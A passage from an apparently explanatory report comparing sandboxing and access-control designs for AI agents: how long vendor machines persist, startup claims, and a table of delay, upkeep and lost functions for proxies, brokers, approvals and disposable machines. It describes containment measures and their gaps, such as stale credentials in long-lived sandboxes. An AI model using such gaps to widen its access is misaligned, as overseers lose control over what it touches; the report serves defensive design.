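Products differ in how long they keep their machines. Each of Claude Code's cloud sessions gets a fresh virtual machine, but when the session is idle, the machine pauses with its files saved, and the user can resume it. Google's machines can last indefinitely if they are used at least once a week, and several agents can share one. NVIDIA warns that old sandboxes accumulate credentials, private code and tools that an attacker could use, and suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

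A new machine seems to start quickly. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists partners that run sandboxes for its agents and cites "sub-second startup" for Modal and "millisecond startup time" for Vercel. These are promotional claims with no test described, and they don't include the time to load LibreOffice or copy in the documents.

### Comparing the costs

The delays for package setup and disposable machines come from Vaughan and from Anthropic's announcement. The other entries are estimates based on how each design works, except for the documented limits of Anthropic's GitHub proxy.

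| Design | Delay | Upkeep | Lost functions | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate downloader | One extra file transfer | Low | Links behind a login | None if the user supplies the link |
| Broker with one typed request | One exchange with the service per page | Changes whenever the service does | Everything the broker doesn't offer | None |
| Proxy that adds the key | Probably small | A list of hosts for each key | Few | None |
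| Fixed account or repository | Probably small | Attaching each new one | In GitHub's case, GraphQL and unattached repositories | None |
| Packages installed in advance | Minutes at first, then seconds with a cache | Rebuilding after each patch | New libraries during a task | None |
| Approval of each transfer | Until somebody answers | Low | Unattended work | One per transfer |
| Named operation | Very small | One operation per program | Unplanned combinations of commands | None |
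| Disposable machine | Under a second, according to vendors | Rebuilding its software after each patch | Files and settings from earlier tasks | None |

For most of these designs, the upkeep probably matters more than the delay. An invoice skill that sends scans to one service has only one address to keep current. Agentforce's image policy had more than 20 entries, and nobody at Salesforce had removed the one that had expired.
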